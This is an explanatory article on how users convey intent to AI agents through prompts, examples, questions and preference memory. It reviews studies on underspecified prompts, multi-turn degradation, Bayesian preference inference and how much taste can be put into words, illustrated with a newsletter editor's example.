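# Conveying a user's intent to an AI agent beyond prompts: context, examples and persistent preference memory

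## Why a prompt rarely says everything the user wants

People now give AI agents whole pieces of work, such as a market report, a change to a program or a newsletter draft. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search or a file editor, with little supervision. The user starts it with a prompt, the text that asks for one piece of work. The prompt rarely includes all of the user's intent, which is everything the user wants done, including conditions the user has not stated. Some of these conditions seem too obvious to write down, and others occur to the user only when a draft violates them. Still others are matters of taste, a person's or group's consistent judgement of what is good, which people cannot fully put into words.

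Researchers call a request underspecified when it omits requirements that the user will still apply to the result. Suppose Mara, who edits a weekly science newsletter, tells an agent, "Draft this week's newsletter." She will judge the draft by requirements she hasn't stated. It should be under 900 words, because readers complain when it runs over, and its tone should be dry and a little amused. It should cover what she considers newsworthy, without presenting a mouse study as a cure. There are also people she would rather not offend, including a sponsor that makes batteries and a retired astronomer who writes in about every error.

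### What the model reads

A language model works from its context, which is everything it can read when it answers: the prompt, any examples and files, earlier turns of the conversation and any stored notes. Mara's back issues affect the draft only if she or some software adds them to the context. When the context doesn't specify something, the model relies on patterns from its training, so Mara is likely to get something close to a typical science newsletter.

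She could paste in three issues she was proud of. Each is a demonstration, an example of finished work that the user wrote, edited or approved. Placing a few examples in the context is called few-shot prompting. It doesn't change the model, and its effect ends when the examples drop out of the context. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's internal parameters, so its effect persists without any examples in the context, but it takes more data and someone able to run the training.

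Fine-tuning also explains why models follow instructions. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, recounts how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written and then on people's ratings. Readers preferred the output of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's, even though InstructGPT had about a hundredth as many parameters. A model therefore fills the gaps in Mara's request partly with habits learned from the judgements of people who don't know her.

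An agent adds its searches, the pages it opens and its notes to its context, so an early misreading of the request can affect everything it collects afterwards. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied this in research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. They logged three junior researchers for two weeks and compared the first and last wording of questions the researchers reformulated. In 176 pairs, the final version contained information missing from the first. The first version lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of these pairs, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

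Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4. The reports on the stripped questions covered less of what the full questions had asked for, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem. The agents' search terms drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. Most often the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Removing preferences did less damage than removing scope or terminology. However, the scoring mostly measured coverage of a research question, so it would register a missing date range more readily than a tone Mara dislikes.

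### Ways of conveying intent

Mara has several ways to close the gap, and they differ mainly in when she pays for them and how long the benefit lasts.

| Method | What it costs the user | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Thinking of each requirement and writing it down | One task or conversation |
| Answers to the model's questions | Short replies, and the interruption | One conversation, unless something saves the answers |
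| Examples | Finding and choosing good ones | While they stay in the context; longer after fine-tuning |
| Edits and ratings | Time spent correcting, which an editor may spend anyway | The current draft, unless the system learns from them |
| Standing instruction file | Writing it once, then keeping it current | Every session, until someone changes it |
| Preference memory | Little at the start; later, checking what it holds | Across sessions, until the user or the system removes an entry |

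Elicitation means drawing out what a user wants by asking questions or showing them cases to judge. An instruction file is a text that an agent reads at the start of every session, such as the AGENTS.md files that programmers keep beside their code. A stored preference is a statement about how a user wants things done, kept from one session to the next. The preference memory is the system that writes, updates, retrieves and applies these statements, and several commercial assistants now have one. Storing preferences also creates a risk of over-application, which means applying one where the user would not want it, such as using Mara's dry amusement in an obituary.

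### Leaving requirements out, and putting them all in

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters when a prompt omits a requirement that a model might guess. They chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected candidate requirements from published prompts, a model's brainstorming and an analysis of faulty outputs, and kept twenty that at least one of three human annotators considered important. One requirement was that travel advice should mention visa rules, and another was that a product description should be easy to skim. Each test prompt stated ten of a task's twenty requirements, rotated so that all appeared equally often. Short programs or a second language model then checked the outputs. The model's judgments matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

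Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did so most often for format requirements (70.7%), where most users want much the same thing, and least often for conditional requirements (22.9%), which apply only in certain circumstances, like a warning about the weather. Mara's battery sponsor is a conditional requirement that matters in perhaps one issue out of ten, and a model would not infer it from what good newsletters usually do.

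The guesses were also unstable. When the surrounding prompt changed, success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as on stated ones. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3, and found that 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy across updates, almost double the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be skimmable when the prompt did not ask for it. Yang and colleagues regard this as a problem for developers more than for ordinary users, who can retry until an answer satisfies them. Mara's situation is closer to a developer's, because she sends the same request every week and the model behind it changes without her doing anything.

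Running a request several times will not reliably reveal what the prompt left out. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short programming problems with details removed. In between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks, all ten generated programs behaved identically. The models had settled on one reading, and their agreement looked like confidence. Rewording the prompt cannot supply the missing details either. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), complete prompts beat incomplete ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points in mathematics, medicine and coding, and the missing facts had to come from the user.

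Models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many at once. Yang and colleagues found that a requirement stated alone was met 98.7% of the time. With nineteen stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, the smaller model. At an 85% average, if the misses were independent, only about one answer in twenty would satisfy all nineteen. Some requirements conflicted, but others were met less often for no visible reason. For example, the success rate for the instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3% on GPT-4o. An automatic search for which requirements to state and which to leave to the model's default behavior raised Llama's average by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

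This evidence rests on sixty requirements, many of them proposed by a language model, and on prompts that Yang and colleagues assembled themselves. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The nearest check on newer ones is *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), which asked 17 models to draft documents under as many as 80 constraints. When each constraint applied to one section of an outline, the leading models did well. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1, and on short documents it slipped only from 0.97 with few constraints to 0.93 with the most. Claude Fable 5 fell further, from 0.92 to 0.81. When the constraints applied to the whole text, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 and no model passed 0.85, although these tasks carried about a tenth as many constraints. The two kinds of task are not strictly comparable, and the model that did much of the grading agreed only moderately with human graders.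 Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that, wherever she can, Mara should attach a rule to the part of the newsletter it governs, such as "Keep the lead item under 200 words", rather than write a page of rules for the whole newsletter.

Models still struggle with large numbers of rules when a single miss counts as failure. Kutomanov's review includes a 2026 test in which Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, however Eliav laid out the list. Detail can also mislead models. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports 47 programming problems that became solvable for at least two models, and harder for none, when the wording was vaguer or less detailed. These cases are exceptions, but they suggest that a longer prompt is not always better.

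### When requirements arrive piece by piece

Most people do not write long prompts. They ask for a draft, look at it and add what they forgot. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how much this habit hurts the results. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards", small pieces that together carry the same information. One instruction was a school arithmetic problem about a boy making snowballs. The first shard is the question of how long he needs before he is ready for the fight, and later shards add that he makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A language model simulated a user who had the full instruction and revealed at most one shard per turn.

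The experiment tested fifteen models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, with ten runs per instruction and more than 200,000 conversations in all. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was split across a conversation instead of given all at once. In a control, the models received all the pieces together as a bulleted list and kept 95.1% of their original performance, which rules out the splitting itself as the cause.

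Laban and colleagues separated the loss into two components, aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of one instruction, roughly its score on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went. They tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own faulty attempt. Splitting the instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause this.

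ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named the work one of its outstanding papers. The test favored the models in some ways. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note that each model got credit for its best answer across all turns, and that the simulated user never changed its mind. But the test also gave the models one fact per message, which real people rarely do. The tasks all had answers that a program or a rubric could score, and creative writing was left for later work, so we can't assume the 39% applies to Mara's newsletter.

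Newer models still lose accuracy when a request arrives in pieces, though less than older ones did. The Decoder reported in February 2026, in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the same benchmark and scored only the final answer. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Training can narrow the gap further. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) taught small open models to answer a piecemeal request as they would answer the complete one, and recovered 92 to 100% of single-turn performance.

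Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the harm, since these become part of the context too. They replayed finished conversations, replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations now succeeded, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones now failed. The average gain was small, and coding results got worse. Wiping the history removes useful work along with mistakes, so an editor who has spent four messages improving a paragraph has reason to keep the history.

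Laban and colleagues give users simpler advice. When a conversation goes wrong, they suggest asking the model to consolidate everything said so far, then starting a new conversation with that summary. Mara's summary would put the word limit, the mouse studies and the sponsor into one request. It would leave out anything she never typed, and next Thursday she will have to supply all of these details again unless she has saved them somewhere the agent will read.

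## Theory: what examples, choices and questions can reveal about a preference

Mara will never type out all her requirements, but an agent can observe when she picks one draft over another, cuts a paragraph, pastes in an old issue or answers a question. Preference inference means reasoning backward from such actions to the intent behind them. Economists and roboticists worked on it long before language models could write newsletters. Roboticists call it inverse reinforcement learning, which means using a person's behavior to find their reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the person wants it.

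### How one choice changes a belief

The agent starts with several hypotheses about what the user wants and gives each a prior probability. It also needs a model of how likely each choice would be if a given hypothesis were true. People don't always pick the option they like best, so researchers usually assume some noise. The standard version is the Boltzmann model:

P(choice c, if hypothesis h is true) = exp(β · r(c)) / sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all the options c′

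Here r(c) is the score of option c under hypothesis h, and β measures how reliably the person picks high-scoring options. At β = 0 she picks at random, so her choices reveal nothing. When β is large, she almost always picks the highest-scoring option. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))). Bayes' rule then multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add to one.

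Suppose Mara cares either about shortness (H1) or about plain words (H2), and the agent gives each a prior probability of 0.5. In either case, she picks the draft that fits her preference with probability 0.8. The agent shows her a short technical draft and a long plain one, and she picks the short one. That choice had a probability of 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H2, so the agent's probability for H1 rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

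Now suppose the agent had offered a short plain draft and a long technical one. Under both hypotheses, she takes the short plain draft with probability 0.8, so the belief stays at 0.5, even after fifty such choices. Choosing examples well therefore matters more than having many. If every back issue Mara pastes in is both short and plain, the agent can't tell which quality she would give up when the two conflict.

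The calculation only shifts probability among the listed hypotheses. If Mara chose the short drafts because the long ones happened to annoy her battery sponsor, an explanation that isn't on the list, the agent would still assign a probability of 0.94 to shortness.

### Edits and examples as choices

Mara rarely compares two drafts side by side. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the same formula to most of the other things people do when they work with a robot. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never saw those options laid out. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. Applied to the newsletter, the idea looks like this:

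| What Mara does | Assumed options | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two drafts | The two drafts | The one she picked suits her better |
| Supplies a finished issue | Every issue she could have written | This one suits her better than most of the others |
| Rewrites a sentence | Every change she could have made | Her version is better, and nearby sentences may need the same change |
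| Stops the agent halfway | Stopping it, or letting it finish | The draft was heading somewhere she didn't want |
| Gives a thumbs-down | Thumbs up or thumbs down | The draft was worse than she expected |

A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because the person chose it over more alternatives. But the agent has to guess what those alternatives were. If Mara left a clumsy paragraph alone because she had run out of time, an agent that assumes she considered every possible edit will count the paragraph as approved. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the alternatives can make the inference worse.

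The same reasoning applies to instructions. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Different kinds of feedback can also be combined by multiplying their probabilities, if they are independent once the preference is known. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues let a robot choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were most informative early, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustment. Mara would therefore show the agent a few back issues first, then choose between pairs of drafts that differ in one respect.

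### What a question is worth

The agent can also ask Mara, but this interrupts her. Suppose a wrong guess causes her 10 minutes of rework and a question takes 1 minute of her time. The agent will draft according to the more probable hypothesis, so the expected rework is 10 minutes times the probability that this hypothesis is wrong. If the agent's belief in the hypothesis is 0.5, the expected rework is 5 minutes. At 0.8 it is 2 minutes, and at 0.94 it is 0.6 minutes. The agent should therefore ask in the first two cases and draft without asking in the third.

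This assumes that Mara's answers are always right. If they are right only 80% of the time, like her choices, asking when the agent's belief is at 0.5 still cuts the expected rework from 5 minutes to 2. Asking when it is at 0.8 leaves the expected rework at 2 minutes and takes a minute of Mara's time. An answer that confirms the belief raises it to 0.94, and one that contradicts it lowers it to 0.5, so neither gives the agent a reason to switch to a different draft.

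Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information: the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate it and ask a question only when it exceeded the penalty for asking. They tested the rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal, so the same degree of doubt could justify a question in the diagnosis task but not in the guessing game.

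A question is useless if the agent would write the same draft whatever the answer, even if the answer removes a lot of uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, using simulated household tasks in which an agent cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Their method satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

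In a question-answering test where users could correct the agent afterwards, the method asked less and relied more on corrections. If Mara could fix a wrong guess in 1 minute instead of 10, guessing would take her half a minute on average even at a belief of 0.5, and no question would be worth asking. Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh asking against guessing in this way. With more reasoning effort, they generally asked fewer questions, and their answers did not consistently improve. The users in these tests were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call trials with real people an important next step.

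### Assistance games

In the calculations so far, the agent infers and Mara simply acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models both sides at once, in what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over them. Because the reward is shared, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, although neither is an explicit goal of the game.

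In their small example, the human makes two office supplies, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot learns that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

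The best piece of work is therefore not always the best example to show an agent. An agent may learn less from the issue Mara is proudest of than from one in which she cut a good joke to stay under 900 words, because the cut reveals a trade-off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. Robots learned more from routes chosen to instruct them than from routes an expert would take for her own benefit.

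The ideal solution assumes that the two sides can agree on a strategy beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. The solution is also hard to compute. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly handled about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds. The paper's own method works in an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

In the version of the game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human's best action depends on the robot's current beliefs, which she can work out because both sides know the starting assumptions. But Mara doesn't know what her agent believes about her unless it shows her, so she has to guess which example would correct it.

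### Reading examples that someone chose in order to teach

What an agent should infer from examples depends on how the person chose them. Suppose Mara pastes in three issues, and none has a joke in the lead item. If she grabbed the latest three, the lack of jokes means little. If she selected them to show what she wants, it may mean that lead items should be serious. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when the agent doesn't know how the examples were chosen.

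They distinguish a literal human, who just pursues her goal, from a pedagogic one, who acts so as to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the first kind of human and a pedagogic robot assumes the second. Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings always rank the same way, apart from ties:

1. pedagogic human with pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human with literal robot
3. literal human with literal robot
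4. literal human with pedagogic robot

The proof assumes only that each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects, and that the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does. It follows that mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching is worse than mistaking teaching for ordinary behavior.

Milli and Dragan then used records of 60 people who had moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of them dangerous. One group knew that another person would learn from their route. The literal robot inferred the dangerous colors more accurately than the pedagogic one when people were not teaching. It was also slightly more accurate when they were, but that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people told to teach did not all teach as the pedagogic model predicted. That model described only 70% of them better than the literal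 model did. Giving the robot a more accurate model of these people did not help.

Mara should pick examples that teach and add a line explaining why she picked each one, since the agent should read the examples literally.

### Telling a preference from a mistake

Suppose half of Mara's back issues run over 900 words. She may like long issues, or she may have been too rushed to cut them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can never tell from behavior alone which such explanation is right, even if the observer can predict everything the person will do.

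They describe a person by two hidden parts, a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases and lapses. Observers see only the actions, and any reward function can produce those actions if it is paired with the right planner. The worked example above has this problem too. Mara might want short drafts and pick correctly 80% of the time, or want long drafts and pick against her own wishes 80% of the time. She would choose short drafts at the same rate either way. The agent ruled out the second possibility only by assuming that people tend to choose what they like.

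Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not help here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, she wants exactly what she does at each moment and never errs. In a third, she wants the opposite of what she does and always fails. A believable account takes much longer to state because it must specify how strongly each bias affects her.

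Economists face a related limit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choice frequencies reveal only differences in value between actions, and that recovering what the person wants and believes requires further assumptions. The noisy-choice formula is also limited, because it contains β only multiplied by the scores. A strong taste applied carelessly can therefore produce the same choice frequencies as a mild taste applied with care.

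People nevertheless often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about reasonable behavior, and propose building such assumptions into machines. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests using cases where people's wants are already known to learn how wants lead to actions.

A bias can even make a person's preference easier to infer, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker avoids a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her route doesn't show her preference. An overoptimistic walker risks the hole and heads for the reward she wants more.

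Mara can also tell the agent that she ran long because of a deadline. That is usually the easiest remedy, though it too relies on an assumption, in this case that she understands her own behavior. An agent that overrules her explanation risks paternalism. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns of this risk when a system reinterprets explicit feedback, and supports doing so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

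### Preferences that form during the asking

All these methods assume that there is a preference to find. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of evidence that people often build one while they answer. In one study, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino were offered two bets. The safer bet gave them 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave them 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet set a higher selling price on the long shot. Apparently they paid more attention to the size of the prize when setting prices and to the odds when choosing.

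The effect also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programs, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. Mara might likewise choose draft A over draft B but give B the higher mark out of ten. Collecting more choices and marks would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the method of asking rather than from random error.

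The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings. They used real incentives and controlled for many possible flaws, but still found the reversals. Later experiments eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic also limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Mara has years of practice and hears from readers when an issue runs long, so her word limit is probably a settled preference. She may have no view yet on whether an agent should draft a colleague's obituary in her voice, and how the agent asks could affect what she decides.

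Similar doubts apply to the ratings that companies use to train models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of such ratings. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many judgments, such as those between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, probably reflect stable preferences. They give four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives rewording, predicts what the person does and fits with related attitudes. An agent could check for the first two by asking Mara again some weeks later, in different words, before treating an answer as permanent.

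Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should act "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value". An agent in that role would lay out the trade-offs and help Mara make up her mind, and so would influence the preferences it is supposed to serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system's success at satisfying expressed preferences cannot show whether it respected people's wishes or shaped them.

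These theoretical results depend on an assumed error rate, an assumed penalty for interruptions and an assumed list of hypotheses. Only studies of people can show how reliably a tired editor chooses between drafts, how much a question disrupts her work, and whether her true reason is on the list. In the GATE experiments, for example, a language model interviewed participants about their preferences. Even a good interviewer will miss some of what Mara knows, because part of an editor's skill is tacit: she can use it without being able to explain it.

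## Records of human judgements: how much of taste can be put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in 1966 with the words "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided it into three kinds. Somatic knowledge is in the body, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and people acquire it by taking part. Relational knowledge could be put into words but goes unspoken, perhaps because one person doesn't realize what the other needs to hear. Mara's battery sponsor is an example, since she could explain the problem in one sentence.

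In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argued in reply to reviewers that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can yet foresee how to spell out collective knowledge. Most skills mix all three. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but according to Collins they cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Mara's sense of how much humor is too much in a story about an illness is probably collective too, because she learned it from colleagues and readers.

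### Three ways to predict a judgement

Records of people's choices can be used to estimate how much of such a standard can be put into words. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled CreativePreferences, a dataset of 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them. It covers code, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. The judgements come from existing records of editors placing articles on a homepage, programmers accepting changes to shared code, reviewers selecting conference papers and readers voting for stories. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, and the rest are totals of votes, likes and similar signals.

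Spangher and colleagues turned these records into 42 tasks, in each of which a model reads texts and predicts which ones people preferred. They compared three kinds of model:

1. Programs (V) check what a computer can verify, such as whether code compiles or how long a text is.
2. Programs plus written criteria (VA) add scores from a language model, which judges each text on points stated in words. One criterion for stories was "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds".
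3. The full model (VAT) is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the texts and the judgements themselves, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has stated.

In the first two cases, a further model learns from past judgements how to weigh the scores. The measure of success is AUC: the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people passed over. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The two gaps are differences in AUC:

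verifiability gap = AUC(VA) − AUC(V)

articulability gap = AUC(VAT) − AUC(VA)

The articulated share expresses the same comparison as a fraction of what the full model can predict beyond guessing:

articulated share = (AUC(VA) − 0.5) / (AUC(VAT) − 0.5)

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt, programs predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.609. Written criteria raised the AUC to 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. The verifiability gap is 0.056, the articulability gap is 0.127, and the articulated share is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%. This is a share of the predictable preference, so it excludes anything that influenced voters but that none of the three models captured.

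### Searching for the missing criteria

A large articulability gap could mean that nobody had thought of the right criteria. Spangher and colleagues drew on 53,413 criteria from published rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and used language models to propose more. In their main search, they showed a model some texts with people's verdicts and asked it what distinguished the preferred ones. They then scored the texts on the proposed criteria, showed the model the cases these criteria got wrong, and repeated the process. They also used HypotheSAEs, a method that finds statistical features separating the two groups and then uses a model to describe what the texts with each feature have in common.

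Spangher and colleagues turned each criterion into both a program and an instruction to a language model acting as judge. An automatic process refined the wording without access to the verdicts, so it could make a criterion clearer but could not tailor it to them. They estimate that ideal wording would add at most 0.05 to the AUC, and an ideal judge at most 0.031.

To estimate what the search had missed, they borrowed capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many animals or species they haven't seen. If much of the latest catch is new, a lot probably remains. Let μ be the fraction of proposals in the last round that were new, and G the improvement in AUC that the search produced. Then:

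value of the missing criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

For the Reddit stories, μ was 0.367 and G was 0.015, so the missing criteria could add about 0.009. That would bring the written criteria to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The formula assumes that a search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested it by stopping seven searches early, at a total of 30 points, and comparing the bound at each point with what later rounds added. They report in a footnote that the bound held at all 30 points, but their detailed results show that it held at only 18. Most of the failures came in early rounds.

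In a harder test, criteria from three other published search methods added more than the bound had allowed on ten of 13 tasks. When Spangher and colleagues combined all the criteria and then added the bound, the average share that criteria could not explain fell from 38% to 21%. The gap disappeared for the BBC's most-read articles and shrank from 0.127 to 0.080 for the Reddit stories. A gap remained on most tasks, but its size depends on how thoroughly someone searches for criteria. No expert wrote criteria for this study, and an experienced editor might supply some that automated searches miss.

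### Removing misleading cues

The full model's lead might also come from cues unrelated to quality, such as the hour someone posted a joke. Spangher and colleagues tested for such cues in three ways. They scrambled the words of a text, because a criterion that measures a joke's pacing should stop working when the words are out of order. They compared texts that shared a suspected cue, such as similar length or the same year, to see whether a criterion still predicted anything. They also had a language model judge whether each remaining feature reflected the quality of the work or the circumstances in which the work appeared. To check these tests, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the tests detected it.

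They compared only texts that shared a cue when the cue was common, and deleted cues where they could. For the remaining cues, they estimated how much of a model's score the cues could predict and subtracted that part.

Subtracting 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC on the Reddit stories from 0.792 to 0.737, still above that of the criteria. But the full model stayed ahead in only three of 13 tasks, and in one of those the margin was within the noise. Spangher and colleagues call this test conservative because a longer story may also be better, so subtracting the effect of length removes some real quality too. They treat the other ten results as uninformative. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a gap is much stronger for Reddit stories and citations of research papers than for the other tasks.

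Even the story result should be read with caution, because a story's posting time and place in the thread predicted its upvotes (AUC 0.829) better than its text did. Among stories in similar positions, the gap was about 30% smaller.

### Which judgements fit into words

In code, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. In humor, fiction and academic research, they captured between 61% and 85%. These figures describe whole domains and rest on the 28 tasks that had a full model. Individual tasks vary more, as this selection from the results of Spangher and colleagues shows:

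| What the model predicts | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which articles editors place prominently on a homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Which mathematics answer wins a bounty | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.738 | 90% |
| Which programming answer the asker accepts | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Which public comments a US agency answers | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
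| Which jokes get upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Which news tweets get more engagement | 0.542 | 0.600 | 0.646 | 68% |
| Which research papers other researchers cite most | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Which Reddit stories get upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Spangher and colleagues list humor with fiction and peer review among the less articulable fields, but they remark in a footnote that jokes can be explained in words. The median articulated share for humor is 85%, the highest in that group. Humor is unusual mainly because programs alone captured only 30%. One of the strongest criteria was whether a joke sets up a false expectation and then reveals the truth, which a language model can judge but a simple program can't.

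Two people also compared two groups of texts. In the first group, the full model's ratings were much higher than ratings based on the criteria, while in the second the ratings were closer. They noticed clear writing, twists and novelty in the first group, but often struggled to describe these qualities beyond naming them.

Descriptions can still capture much of what the criteria miss. In a separate experiment, a language model described each Reddit story in 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria. Spangher and colleagues trained a model on these descriptions and the votes. Its advantage over the criteria was 77% as large as that of a model trained on the complete stories. The descriptions covered events and tone and rarely passed judgement, so the model still had to learn from the votes what readers liked. For these stories, stating general rules seems to have been harder than describing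 what was on the page. Mara may also find it hard to state a rule for a good lead item, even if she can easily describe ten leads and mark the ones she likes.

### Larger groups, larger gaps

The articulability gap tended to be larger when more people contributed to a judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Selections by editors and prize juries were the easiest to put into words, and votes by large communities were the hardest. Among research papers, the articulated share was 64% for prizes, 61% for conference acceptance and 58% for citations.

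Spangher and colleagues consider this consistent with Collins's idea of collective knowledge. But the number of judges largely depends on the type of decision, since one person accepts an answer while a crowd votes on a story. The correlation could therefore be due to other differences between voting and editing rather than group size.

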